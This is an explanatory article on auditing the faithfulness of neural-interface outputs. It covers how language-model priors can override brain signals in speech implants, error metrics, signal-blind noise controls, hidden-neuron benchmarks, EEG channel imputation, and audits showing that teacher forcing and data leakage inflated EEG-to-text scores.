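# Whether AI-assisted neural interfaces report faithfully, and how to audit their outputs

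## How a neural interface produces its output, and what it can be checked against

A neural interface records brain activity and turns it into an output such as text, speech, an image or the movement of a cursor. Some restore communication to people who cannot speak because of paralysis, and others are used to study how the brain represents language or pictures. A learned model called the neural decoder maps the recording to sounds, letters, words or image features. The recording is noisy and captures only part of the brain's activity, so the decoder, often with the help of a language model or an image generator, fills in what is missing before anyone sees or hears the output.

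An output is faithful if the user's brain activity determines its content and that content matches what the user meant, did or perceived. Fluency is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a language model can turn almost any input into a plausible sentence. An auditor needs to know where the system can add content that did not come from the brain signal, and needs a record of what the output should have been.

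### What the recordings pick up

Intracortical electrodes are fine needles in the outer layer of the brain that detect the firing of nearby neurons. They give the most detailed signal, but from a very small area. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences from two electrode arrays, each 3.2 mm square. When they reran the decoding with different numbers of electrodes, each doubling cut the error rate by about 43%, so the arrays evidently missed useful activity. Other implants rest on the surface of the brain, where they cover a larger area but record the pooled activity of many cells.

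Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp with millisecond timing. It needs no surgery, but the signal is weak, blurred, and contaminated by muscle activity. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), a study of speech decoding from EEG, points out that speaking produces muscle activity at the scalp far larger than the brain signal. When a drug paralyzes the muscles, most scalp power above 20 Hz disappears.

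Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neural currents with sensors around the head. Its timing is as fine as EEG's, and like EEG it cannot resolve small groups of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain but measures blood oxygenation, which follows neural activity slowly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a typical setting of one scan every two seconds, with the brain divided into cubes 2.6 mm wide. At a conversational 160 words a minute, a person says about five words between scans.

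### From electrodes to a sentence on the screen

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete chain from electrodes to text. The participant, T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. He uses his implant at home. Suppose he tries to say "we did not hear the wren today".

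Four arrays of 64 electrodes sit in the part of his cortex that controls speech movements. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold and measures the power of the signal's high-frequency part, producing 512 numbers in total. It rescales these numbers against the preceding 5 to 20 attempts because the signal drifts. Activity elsewhere in the brain isn't recorded, so later stages can't use it.

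A neural network then produces 41 probabilities every 80 milliseconds: one for each of 39 English phonemes (speech sounds), one for silence, and one for a "blank" that adds no new sound. Because nobody knows exactly when T15 attempts each phoneme, the network learns from whole sentences of known wording through connectionist temporal classification, a training method that works out which parts of the recording match which phonemes. This is the first step where a model fills in what the recording leaves unclear. If the vowel of "wren" is unclear, the network divides its probability between that vowel and similar ones, such as the vowel of "rain", according to what it learned from earlier sentences.

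The next stage, a beam search, builds candidate sentences piece by piece, keeping only the best-scoring partial ones. It draws its words from a dictionary of more than 125,000. In *LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an open-source decoder for the same kind of recording, a run of phonemes that begins no listed word gets a score of minus infinity. A surname missing from the dictionary cannot appear on the screen, however clear the signal, and some listed word will appear instead.

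During the search, an n-gram model, essentially a table of how often each word follows the few words before it, adds a score to every candidate. This score alone determines the choice between words such as "there" and "they're", because they have the same phonemes and the network's output can't distinguish them.

When T15 stops speaking, a large language model rescores the surviving candidates. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (Cinà, 2026) examined this stage on T15's published recordings, with up to 100 candidates for each sentence. The search ranked the correct sentence first 68% of the time and included it somewhere in the list 89% of the time. In the other 11% of cases, no rescoring could have produced it. The highest-scoring sentence is shown on the screen and, if T15 wishes, spoken in a synthetic voice modelled on his own from before the illness.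 Listeners don't hear the other candidates, even those that scored nearly as high.

Some systems built for public benchmarks go further and have a language model write the final sentence. Feghhi and colleagues trained theirs to produce the true sentence from ten candidates, each from a separately trained copy of the network. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) used GPT-4 to merge the outputs of 29 decoders. This lowers error rates but adds another way for invented content to enter the output. A rescorer can only pick a sentence that the search assembled from phoneme evidence, whereas a language model that writes the sentence can include a word that no candidate contained.

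Error rates from before and after the language model show how much the final text depends on this completion. Willett and colleagues published both for a participant known as T12. The network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If those errors were independent, a three-phoneme word would be decoded correctly only about half the time, yet with a 125,000-word vocabulary the system got 23.8% of words wrong. With a 50-word vocabulary, the phoneme error rate was slightly higher, at 21.4%, but the word error rate fell to 9.1%. Applying a better language model afterwards to the same large-vocabulary recordings reduced the word error rate from 23.8% to 17.4%.

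Willett and colleagues concluded that good decoding was not overly reliant on the language model, since the raw phonemes often made sense. Feghhi and colleagues write that neural encoders rely heavily on the language model because the datasets are small. Both views are consistent with the figures, since most of the phonemes came from the signal, but turning an imperfect string of phonemes into the right words took a good deal of outside knowledge.

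### The scoring rule

Decoders of this kind rank candidate sentences by a rule that comes from Bayes' theorem:

log p(sentence | signal) = log p(signal | sentence) + λ log p(sentence) + constant

The first term on the right measures how well the recording fits the sentence. The second is the prior: how likely the sentence is before any recording. The constant is the same for every candidate and does not affect the ranking. With λ = 1 the rule is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. Other values make it a weighted score, with λ = 0 ignoring the language model and larger values giving it more say. (The phoneme network really estimates the probability of phonemes given the signal, and decoders use that figure in place of the first term.)

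Developers usually pick λ by trial. Cinà tuned the weights on 419 sentences and tested on 978 others. *iPhoneme* (2026), another decoder for people with ALS, sets λ to 1.0. Many teams put the weight on the neural term instead. That weight is 0.3 in T15's published pipeline, according to Cinà, and 0.5 in *ALIGN* (2026) for the same participant. The equivalent λ is 1 divided by the weight, or about 3.3 and 2 respectively.

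The network scores many overlapping stretches of signal as though each were new evidence, which inflates its total. A weight below 1 partly corrects for this, so those numbers don't mean that the language model counts three times or twice as much as the brain. Still, the designers choose the weight, and their choice determines how much neural evidence an unlikely sentence needs to be chosen.

This example uses invented numbers for the second-to-last word of T15's sentence. The neural signal favours "wren" over "rain" by 3 to 1, but the language model favours "rain" after "we did not hear the" by 20 to 1. When the language model's weight, λ, is 1, the combined odds are 20 to 3 for "rain", a probability of 20/23, or about 87%. The two words are equally likely when λ is about 0.37, and the probability of "rain" exceeds 99% when λ is 2.

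Choosing "rain" leads to fewer errors over many cases like this one. Suppose both ratios are accurate and the same situation comes up 23 times. On 20 of those occasions, the user meant "rain" and a noisy signal happened to point to "wren". Following the signal alone would get those 20 wrong, while the combined rule gets only 3 wrong. On those 3 occasions, the user meant the bird, but the output is an ordinary sentence about the weather. The same calculation corrects some words and invents others, and nothing in the output shows which is which. For example, Card and colleagues report that T15 marked the sentence "thank you and i will have this later" as having a single wrong word, and a reader can only guess which word it was.

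The calculation also assumes that the language model's odds match the speaker's usage. For a birdwatcher who mentions wrens as often as rain, the signal's 3 to 1 odds would be correct, and a decoder still using the language model's 20 to 1 would be wrong three times in four. Yang and colleagues identify names, negations and unusual expressions as most exposed to this error, because the meaning of the message may depend on a low-probability choice.

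### Noise, fabrication and unintended messages

An interface can fail its user in three ways, which call for different remedies.

Noisy errors originate in the recording. For example, a user attempts to say "wren", but noise makes the signal look more like "rain", so the decoder outputs "rain". Such errors tend to resemble the intended sounds. Willett and colleagues found that their network most often confused phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. More electrodes or a second attempt can help, because the noise will differ across electrodes and attempts.

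Fabricated content is plausible content that the model supplied and the brain signal did not support. In the worked example, the signal favoured the right word, "wren", but the prior overrode it. Repetition helps less with this kind of error, because if the user says the sentence again and the signal again favours "wren" by 3 to 1, the output will again be "rain". In practice, a wrong word can come partly from noise and partly from the prior, and the final text alone does not show how much each contributed.

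The third failure is accurate decoding of something the user did not mean to send. A person may silently rehearse a reply and then decide not to send it. If the interface prints it anyway, the user has lost control of the message even though every word is correct. A better decoder makes this problem worse. The remedy is to let the user control whether output is released. Yang and colleagues describe a system for inner speech that does this by waiting for a keyword the user says internally.

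### What the output can be checked against

Ground truth is an independent record of what the output should have been. Which record exists depends on the task.

| Record | What it establishes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentence | The exact words the user had to attempt | Accuracy on sentences of the user's own choosing |
| Logged keystrokes | Which key the person pressed, and when | Whether the finger hit the intended key; how the decoder would do for someone who cannot type |
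| Image shown or story played | What reached the eyes or ears | What the person noticed, understood or imagined |
| Recording withheld from the model | The real activity of neurons that the model had to estimate | The activity of neurons that nobody has recorded; what any of it meant to the person |

Speech implants are usually checked against prompted sentences. In a copy task, the user attempts to say or type a sentence shown or played to them, so a computer can compare the output with the right answer word by word. The comparison is exact, but it somewhat overstates how well the system works in everyday use. Card and colleagues report that accuracy in independent conversation was not consistently as high as with prompts.

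Part of the reason may be that developers can fit the prior to the prompts. Feghhi and colleagues tuned their language model on the benchmarks' sentences, and skipping that step raised the share of wrong words from 14.2% to 15.9% on one benchmark. Another risk is that test sentences repeat text from the training data. Cinà found that the text of 83 of his 978 test sentences also appeared in the sentences used to train the phoneme network, although excluding them changed none of his conclusions.

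When a user composes a message freely, there is no outside transcript to check the output against. Researchers rely instead on the user's own ratings and corrections, as they did for the implant at home. These are valuable evidence because nobody else knows what the user meant, but they are not independent, because the user has already read the decoder's suggestion. Users who cannot respond reliably cannot provide this evidence.

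### Counting errors

The standard measure for text is the word error rate (WER). It adds the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) in the output and divides by the number of words in the correct sentence (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the decoder turns "we did not hear the wren today" into "we did hear the rain today". It has dropped one of the seven words and replaced another, so the WER is 2/7, or 29%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation for characters. The correct sentence has 30 characters, including spaces. Deleting "not" and its space takes four edits and changing "wren" to "rain" takes three, so the CER is 7/30, or 23%.

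Suppose the output had been "we could not hear a wren today". Two substitutions again give a WER of 29%. Changing "did" to "could" takes four character edits and "the" to "a" takes three, so the CER is again 23%. The two outputs have the same scores, but this one keeps the meaning, while the earlier one reverses it and no longer mentions the wren.

Because inserted words count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. If the user says "yes" and the screen shows "yes i would like that", the WER is 400%. Yang and colleagues list an MEG decoder whose WER was 192.5%, partly because its reconstructions were too long. Measures of similarity in meaning penalize paraphrase less, but Yang and colleagues warn that they can also give a high score to a sentence with a changed name or a lost negation.

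Results over many sentences depend on how they are averaged. Card and colleagues divide all the errors in a session by all the words, so that very short sentences don't count too much. None of these figures distinguishes noise from fabrication, because a substituted word counts the same whatever caused it. Reporting the phoneme error before the language model is applied, as Willett and colleagues did, helps a little. A more direct test is to remove the brain signal.

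### Taking the brain signal away

In a signal-blind control, the experimenter replaces the brain recording with noise, synthetic data or another trial's recording, leaves the rest of the test unchanged, and measures how much the score drops. If it barely drops, the original score was not evidence of decoding. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) reports that a language model conditioned on fMRI scans picked the right answer from 100 options in 42% of trials, compared with 1% for guessing. The score came from the text that preceded each answer, and when the experimenters removed that text, accuracy fell to about zero. Noise tests have cast similar doubt on several systems that turn EEG into sentences.

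The opposite result, a score that drops sharply on noise, proves much less. Yang and colleagues note that a decoder trained on real recordings may fail on white noise just because the input is unfamiliar. Noise also removes all the information in the recording at once, so a decoder that relied only on pauses, sentence length or jaw movements would fail as badly as one that used the neural response to each word.

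*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) shows how a careless control could mislead. A widely used method for decoding heard words from MEG cuts the recording into overlapping windows that start at each word, and the overlap reveals how long each word lasted. The method scored 22.3% on real recordings and 22.0% on synthetic signals that had no brain activity but kept the overlap. On synthetic signals with no brain activity and no trace of the words' timing, it scored 5.8%. An experimenter who ran only this last control would have wrongly credited brain activity with the difference between 5.8% and 22.3%.

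So the replacement has to remove only the link between brain activity and content, and keep anything else that might explain the score. Another trial's recording is often better than noise, because it has the same amplitude, rhythm and drift as the real one. The experimenter still has to match the length and timing of the two trials, or the swap will remove those cues too. Training a new decoder on the signal-blind input prevents it from scoring badly just because the input is unfamiliar, and shows how much of the score can be reached without a brain recording.

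*AVID* (2026) is a set of fMRI scans of people picturing scenes in response to what they heard. Nine participants each contributed responses to 160 stimuli kept out of training, and a fixed language model turned the scans into captions. The experimenters also ran two signal-blind controls, each 50 times per participant. Captions from the real scans scored higher than both controls on all four measures of caption quality. This is good evidence that the scans contributed information specific to the stimulus, but it does not make every word of a caption trustworthy, because a decoder can beat its controls on average while the language model still supplies most of the detail.

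An EEG decoder that relies on jaw muscle activity could also pass the trial-swapping test, because swapping trials removes the muscle activity that accompanied a word along with the brain activity. To rule this out, researchers need to check whether sensors on the face or near the eyes predict the words as well as the scalp electrodes do.

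## Estimating the activity of neurons that were not recorded

Even a large implant records only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the area where it sits. From the working channels, a model can estimate what the other neurons were doing or what a broken electrode would have recorded. Its output is a firing rate or a voltage trace, so nobody can spot an error just by looking, as they might with a garbled sentence. But an experimenter can easily check the model by hiding a working channel from it and comparing its estimate with the actual recording.

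The estimate is possible because neurons don't fire independently. The activity of neurons in one area tends to rise and fall together in a few recurring patterns, so recordings from a hundred of them contain a good deal of information about their neighbours.

### How the models fill the gap

A latent-variable model explains the spikes of many neurons with a few shared signals, called latents, that no electrode measures directly. *LFADS* (Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used one, Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems. It estimates the latents for a single trial, such as a monkey's one-second reach towards a target.

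An encoder network first reads the trial's spikes both forwards and backwards in time and turns them into a probability distribution over starting states. A second network, the generator, takes a starting state drawn from that distribution and runs forward on its own, step by step, without receiving any spikes. In the simplest version, everything it produces has to follow from that starting state. At each step, weighted sums of the generator's state give a small number of factors, which are the shared signals. Each neuron then has its own weights on those factors:

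rate of neuron n at time t = exp(wₙ · f(t) + bₙ)

Here f(t) is the list of factors, wₙ is the neuron's list of weights, bₙ sets its baseline, and the exponential keeps the rate positive. LFADS treats the spikes as random draws from a Poisson distribution with that rate. Training adjusts all the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded spikes, with a penalty if the starting states are too far from a fixed prior.

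The model can predict a hidden neuron only after learning weights for it from trials where that neuron's spikes were available. On a test trial, the encoder receives only the other neurons' spikes and produces factors, which the hidden neuron's weights convert into a firing rate.

Masked-prediction models learn by reconstructing blanked-out parts of the recording, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words. They learn which visible spikes predict the hidden ones, without a generator or other explicit account of how activity evolves. *Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* (2024) describes two versions of the Neural Data Transformer (NDT). The original hides whole time bins, and its successor hides small groups of neurons at single time steps. *STNDT* (Le and Shlizerman, 2022) added a mechanism that relates neurons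 to one another as well as moments in time.

### Scoring a prediction against real spikes

*Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) turned the hidden-neuron test, known as co-smoothing, into a public competition on recordings from monkeys. The main dataset, MC_Maze, has 182 neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey reaching around barriers in a virtual maze. According to *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026), the official split makes 137 neurons visible and hides 45. Developers get all the neurons for the training trials but only the visible ones for the 574 test trials. The hidden neurons' spikes from the test trials are stored only on EvalAI, the platform that hosts the competition, so developers cannot tune a model to them directly.

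Hiding some neurons from a model matters because the model can reproduce the ones it was given and learn little else. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) calls this a common failure of such models.

The score is in bits per spike:

bits per spike = [L(predicted rates) − L(constant rate)] / (n log 2)

L is the log-likelihood of the hidden neuron's real spikes under a Poisson distribution, n is the number of spikes, and the constant rate is the neuron's average firing rate. Dividing by log 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. A score of zero means the model did no better than the constant rate, and a negative score means it did worse.

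Suppose a hidden neuron fires 4 spikes in 8 time bins, an average of 0.5 per bin. The model predicts 0.8 spikes per bin for the first half of the trial and 0.2 for the second. Three of the spikes fall in the first half and one in the second. Both predictions expect 4 spikes in total, so the formula reduces to the average, over the spikes, of log₂(predicted rate / average rate):

[3 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 1 × log₂(0.2/0.5)] / 4 = (2.03 − 1.32) / 4 ≈ 0.18 bits per spike

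If the model had predicted 0.95 and 0.05, it would have been right about which half was busier, but the one spike in the quiet half would have lowered its score to −0.14. Unlike word error rate, this measure penalizes a model for making things up with confidence.

Spikes are partly random, so the best possible score has no fixed value such as 1. If 0.8 and 0.2 were the neuron's true rates, a model that predicted them exactly would average only about 0.28 bits per spike over a long recording. Scores also depend on how much each neuron's rate varies, so Pei and colleagues warn against comparing them across datasets.

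### Current results

Pei and colleagues started the competition with several established methods. The simplest smooths each visible neuron's spikes over time and predicts the hidden neurons from the result. Another, AutoLFADS, is a version of LFADS that tunes its settings automatically.

| Dataset | Neurons | Smoothed spikes | NDT | AutoLFADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC_Maze (motor cortex, reaching in a maze) | 182 | 0.211 | 0.329 | 0.346 |
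| MC_RTT (motor cortex, reaching to random targets) | 130 | 0.147 | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| Area2_Bump (touch and body-position area, arm sometimes pushed) | 65 | 0.154 | 0.267 | 0.259 |
| DMFC_RSG (frontal cortex, judging time intervals) | 54 | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.181 |

The neural networks scored higher on every dataset, though only slightly on MC_RTT, where targets appear unpredictably and movements rarely repeat. Scores on MC_Maze have risen gradually since then. *GRAFT* (2026) reports 0.374 for a single model and 0.387 for an ensemble, the best published result on that dataset. At 0.387, the predicted rate at the moments of real spikes is typically about 1.3 times the neuron's average. Such predictions are useful for studying a population, but they are far too imprecise to show when a particular unrecorded neuron fired.

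*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on a much wider range of brain areas, using recordings from mice making visual decisions. It pretrained some models on 126 mice and adapted them to 13 others. The best model, a masked model called MtM, scored 0.459 bits per spike, compared with 0.421 for LFADS trained separately on each session. Neurons are hidden during most of MtM's training, so the training closely resembles the test. MtM scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is the constant-rate prediction and 1 is a perfect match to every spike count. Much of the shortfall may be due to random spiking that no model could predict.

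Andre and colleagues first trained on the early part of each session and tested on the late part. This made neural prediction so hard that the test barely distinguished between the models, possibly because the recording can't reliably track the same neuron for that long. They switched to alternating five-minute blocks. The published scores therefore apply to periods close in time to the training data, in sessions that averaged about 1.4 hours. The check would need to be repeated for an implant that stays in for years.

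A more basic problem is that the "unrecorded" neurons in these benchmarks were recorded during training, which is how the model learned weights for them. It has no weights for a neuron that was never recorded. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) comes closer to estimating truly unrecorded activity. It combines data from animals with electrodes in different places, so that a model can estimate a whole brain area missing from one animal's recording. The experimenters check the method by withholding an area they did record. The method assumes that the relation between areas is consistent across animals. If it isn't, the estimate will describe the other animals rather than the one being studied.

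### Good predictions from the wrong latents

Researchers often care less about the unrecorded neurons than about the latents, which they interpret as describing what the brain area is computing. Nobody can record a brain's true latents, so researchers usually test methods for estimating them on simulated systems whose latents are known.

Sussillo and colleagues did this with the Lorenz system, three equations that produce a chaotic path. They used it to drive 30 simulated neurons and gave LFADS only the spikes. LFADS recovered 83%, 90% and 82% of the variance in the three true signals, compared with 78%, 73% and 37% for the next best method. They calculated these figures after fitting a linear map from the inferred latents to the true ones, so a good fit shows that the model contains the true signals but does not rule out that it contains others as well.

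LFADS has an optional component that adds an outside input whenever the generator can't explain the spikes on its own. Sussillo and colleagues tested it in another simulation, using a network that received a brief pulse in each trial. LFADS timed most of the pulses correctly, but when the network's own activity was strongly chaotic, it also inferred inputs when there were none. In a real recording, a neuroscientist could easily mistake such an input for a signal from another part of the brain, and Sussillo and colleagues advise caution here.

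Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, asked whether a high score on hidden neurons rules this out. Their simulated "teacher" was a hidden Markov model, a system that moves between a fixed set of states, each of which gives every neuron some probability of firing. The teacher cycled through four states, with occasional random jumps. They trained 400 "student" models, with 4 to 15 states each, on its spikes, then tested the students by having them predict the activity of 50 hidden neurons from that of 20 others.

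All 400 students did well. Dabholkar and Barak then tried to decode the teacher's states from each student's, and each student's states from the teacher's. The teacher's states were easy to decode from any student's, and easier from those of students with higher scores. The error in decoding a student's states from the teacher's varied widely and had little to do with the student's score. One student with eight states began its trials in a side branch that the teacher didn't have, then joined the correct four-state cycle. The states in the branch gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as genuine states did, so the student still predicted the right rates and its score didn't suffer.

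Dabholkar and Barak propose few-shot co-smoothing as a remedy. They freeze the student and use only a few trials to fit a new readout from its latents to another group of neurons. If the student has superfluous copies of a state, the readout needs a separate estimate of the firing probabilities for each copy, with less data for each estimate. In their two-step example, splitting one state in two doubles the expected loss due to estimation error, from 1/(2k) to 1/k for k trials. With thousands of trials both figures are close to zero, so the ordinary test misses the difference.

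With six trials, the new score correlated strongly with how close a student was to the teacher, among students whose ordinary scores were almost the same. Making the ordinary test harder by showing the students fewer neurons did not distinguish students by their closeness to the teacher.

The evidence from real brains is weaker. Dabholkar and Barak trained many LFADS and STNDT models on MC_Maze, where there is no teacher to compare with, so they measured how well each model's latents could be predicted from those of the other high-scoring models. They reasoned that a feature found in only one model is probably an artifact of that model. Few-shot scores with 128 trials tracked this measure, but ordinary scores did not. Two LFADS models scored 0.3647 and 0.3643 on hidden neurons but differed clearly on the measure.

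But an invention that all the models share would pass. Dabholkar and Barak found that LFADS and STNDT models largely agreed on which latents were suspect, which is somewhat reassuring because the two work so differently. However, they used only one real dataset, and they chose the number of trials and another setting because those values separated the models. For now, a good hidden-neuron score supports the predicted firing rates, but conclusions drawn from the latents need further evidence.

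### Missing EEG channels

Hiding channels also works with scalp recordings. The standard way to replace a bad EEG electrode is spherical-spline interpolation, which fits a smooth surface over the head to the readings from the remaining electrodes. It uses no information about the brain, but it does well when electrodes are close together, because the skull blurs the signal and neighbouring electrodes record much the same thing.

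In *ZUNA*, Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on data from 208 public datasets to generate missing EEG channels from those that remain. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. They then removed between 20% and 90% of the channels from several other datasets and compared the model's output with the real signals. ZUNA had a lower error than splines on every dataset, and the difference grew as they removed more channels. They nonetheless warn that ZUNA can "hallucinate" EEG signals, and that users should treat the channels it generates as imputed data, particularly in clinical decisions.

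Higashi (2026) reports less favourable results in *Coordinate-conditioned detector-atom network for montage-agnostic EEG channel completion*. His model builds the missing signal from a learned library of short waveforms rather than by diffusion. On one 59-electrode dataset, the learned waveforms gave a better estimate than splines when only 5 electrodes were left (mean squared error of 32.6 µV² against 48.0), but a worse one when 44 were left (9.3 against 4.5).

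Higashi also shows why an accurate reconstruction can look wrong. The estimate with the smallest squared error is an average over everything the missing signal might have been, so its amplitude is too small. If the estimate has a correlation ρ with the true signal, which has variance σ², then its amplitude is ρ times the true one and its error is (1 − ρ²)σ². For ρ = 0.6, the estimate has 60% of the true amplitude and an error of 0.64σ². Scaling it up to the true amplitude makes it look more like real EEG but raises the error to 2(1 − ρ)σ², or 0.8σ².

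The flattening matters to anyone measuring the strength of a brain rhythm. On maps of alpha waves, a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second, Higashi's model did worse than copying the nearest electrode's signal.

Filling in channels also failed to help with decoding. Higashi tested a classifier that had been trained on full recordings to tell which movement a person was imagining. When all but nine of the channels were filled in, it was right 78% of the time with his model and 80% with splines, compared with 83% on the full recordings. A classifier retrained on only the nine recorded electrodes was more accurate than the original classifier with any method of filling in. The added channels contain nothing about the person that wasn't already in the recorded ones, so their main use is to let existing software run on a headset with fewer electrodes.

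Even a comparison with supposedly real channels needs checking. Higashi found that an earlier evaluation had averaged errors over seven subjects, but three of these were artificial signals that the dataset's makers had included, and the errors on them were large enough to dominate the average. The evaluation also reported an error for splines several times higher than he could reproduce, probably because of a wrong setting, which made the learned method look better than it was.

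Higashi also reran the public code of *Step-Aware Residual-Guided Diffusion for EEG Spatial Super-Resolution* (2025), whose plots show reconstructed waveforms closely following the real ones. In his run, the diffusion stage produced unusable signals because of a mismatch between two parts of the code, and the output came from a simpler network alongside it. He trained part of the system for far fewer rounds than its developers specified and says he may have underestimated it.

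## Sentences decoded from EEG, tested against noise

Since 2022, several research groups have reported systems that translate scalp EEG into whole sentences. Most used ZuCo, a public collection of recordings from people reading English sentences on a screen. The sentence shown serves as the ground truth.

ZuCo 1.0 has EEG recordings from 12 people and ZuCo 2.0 from 18, according to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025). Participants read film reviews and sentences from Wikipedia while an eye tracker followed their gaze. *Exploring the relationship between features calculated from contextual embeddings* reports that participants in the first version wore a 128-channel cap, and that the dataset includes data from the 105 electrodes on the scalp.

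The eye tracker shows which word a reader was looking at, and so which stretch of EEG goes with that word. Software then measures signal strength in eight frequency bands at each of the 105 electrodes, which gives 840 numbers per word. The decoder therefore receives data already divided into words, but someone silently composing a message would not provide those divisions.

In 2022, Wang and Ji published the model on which many later ones build. An encoder network converts the 840 numbers for each word into input for BART, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. BART then writes out the sentence one piece at a time. This is a sequence-to-sequence model, meaning that it turns one sequence (EEG features) into another (words), as translation software turns French into English.

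The usual score, BLEU, also comes from machine translation. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, reduced if the output is too short. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words. In both versions, a correct name counts no more than a correct "the".

### Teacher forcing

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, which in normal use are the ones it has just written. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct word in place of each preceding word it wrote. Developers routinely do this in training because it makes learning faster and more stable. Wang and Ji also did it at test time, as did the developers of DeWave, a well-known later system.

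*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ZuCo. The correct sentence is "Joseph H. Ball (November 3, 1905 - December 18, 1993) was an American politician." Wang and Ji's model wrote "April 23" instead of "December 18". Teacher forcing replaced the wrong date with the right one before the model wrote anything more. Without teacher forcing, the model would have had to continue from the wrong date.

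When the model predicted the word after "was an", it already had the man's name and his dates of birth and death. It correctly predicted "American", then wrote "actor" instead of "politician". The match on "American" raised its score, but any language model trained on a few Wikipedia biographies could have predicted that word without a brain recording. A copy of the model trained on random numbers instead of EEG recordings also ended the sentence with "was an American actor".

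Without teacher forcing, the EEG-trained model produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1920" for someone reading about Ball, a politician. It produced the same sentence, with 1946 as the year, for someone reading a lukewarm film review, so the first output's partial match may not show successful decoding.

### Four combinations of EEG and noise

Jo and colleagues, who include the lead developer of DeWave, tested how much of the score depended on EEG at all. They attached Wang and Ji's encoder to three language models: BART, Pegasus and T5. They trained each one either on EEG or on random numbers, then tested it on either EEG or random numbers, both with and without teacher forcing. These are the BLEU-1 scores, in percent, for the three reading tasks of ZuCo 1.0:

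| Trained on | Tested on | BART | Pegasus | T5 | BART, forced | Pegasus, forced | T5, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 8.47 | 16.64 | 39.31 | 38.18 | 43.50 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 8.58 | 15.42 | 39.34 | 38.30 | 43.53 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 9.12 | 15.95 | 39.67 | 39.10 | 43.47 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 9.06 | 15.54 | 39.69 | 39.17 | 43.63 |

Teacher forcing changed the scores a lot, but using noise instead of EEG barely changed them. The second row shows that models trained on EEG scored as well or nearly as well when tested on noise, so they had barely been using the EEG. The bottom row is even stronger evidence. Those models had never received any EEG and could only have learned what sentences in ZuCo tend to look like, yet with BART and Pegasus they scored slightly higher than the models trained and tested on EEG.

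Without teacher forcing, Wang and Ji's model had a word error rate of 108% when trained and tested on EEG, which is worse than the 100% it would have scored by producing no words at all.

EEG seems to help only when T5 runs without teacher forcing. The EEG-trained model's score dropped from 16.64% on EEG to 15.42% on noise, and from 16.76% to 15.70% on a second mix of reading tasks. The difference is about one matching word in a hundred, and Jo and colleagues give no margin of error. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, later ran eight models on ZuCo, including DeWave, and retrained each on noise for comparison. They found a similar gap for T5, but no statistically distinguishable difference between EEG and noise for any model.

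The journal version of the audit, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), reaches the same conclusion: many of these models do as well on noise, or better. Forced scores have nonetheless remained in use. *EEG-to-Text Translation* (2025) gives a forced BLEU-1 of 44.44% as the best result among the models it compares. Jo and colleagues' T5 reached 43.63% on pure noise, and 45.75% on the second mix of tasks. (The tasks differ somewhat between the two papers, so the comparison is approximate.)

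Jo and colleagues tested one encoder design on recordings of people reading. Their result means the published ZuCo scores can't count as evidence of decoding, but a better decoder might still find information about language in EEG. The result also doesn't apply to the speech implants described earlier, because they never receive the correct words at test time.

Dropping teacher forcing isn't enough by itself, though. GLIM, a more recent system, works without it, but when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fed it random noise in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, it produced fluent sentences built on the same few templates as before, such as "He was...".

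### Test material that leaks into training

Scores can also rise because the test material, or a near copy of it, was in the training data. In ZuCo, many people read the same sentences. If 12 people read a sentence and a developer randomly assigns 80% of all recordings to training, the chance that a test recording of that sentence has none of the other 11 in the training set is 0.2¹¹, or about 1 in 50 million. The language model will therefore have been trained on practically every test sentence, and with teacher forcing the first few words may be enough for it to reproduce the rest.

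Splitting the data by sentence prevents this kind of leakage, because all recordings of a sentence go to the same side. Jo and colleagues split their data this way, and their forced scores were still high.

Leakage between recordings is harder to notice. *Unpacking the Success of Riemannian Tangent Space Decoding for Speech Imagery*, by Tates, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues, examined an influential dataset of people imagining words. The dataset's creators had cut each trial into three overlapping 1.4-second pieces, each starting 0.1 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring pieces were almost identical. Median accuracy in telling two words apart was 89% when the pieces were divided at random between the training and test sets, but 74% when all the pieces of a trial were in the same set.

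Even the remaining 74% was doubtful evidence of inner speech. The decoder did well only when it had to tell a long word from a short one, such as "cooperate" from "in". In one of the two best participants, the useful signal looked like muscle tension, which could build up while someone imagines a longer word. In the other, it came from the back of the head and may have been a response to the written word, which stayed on the screen throughout.

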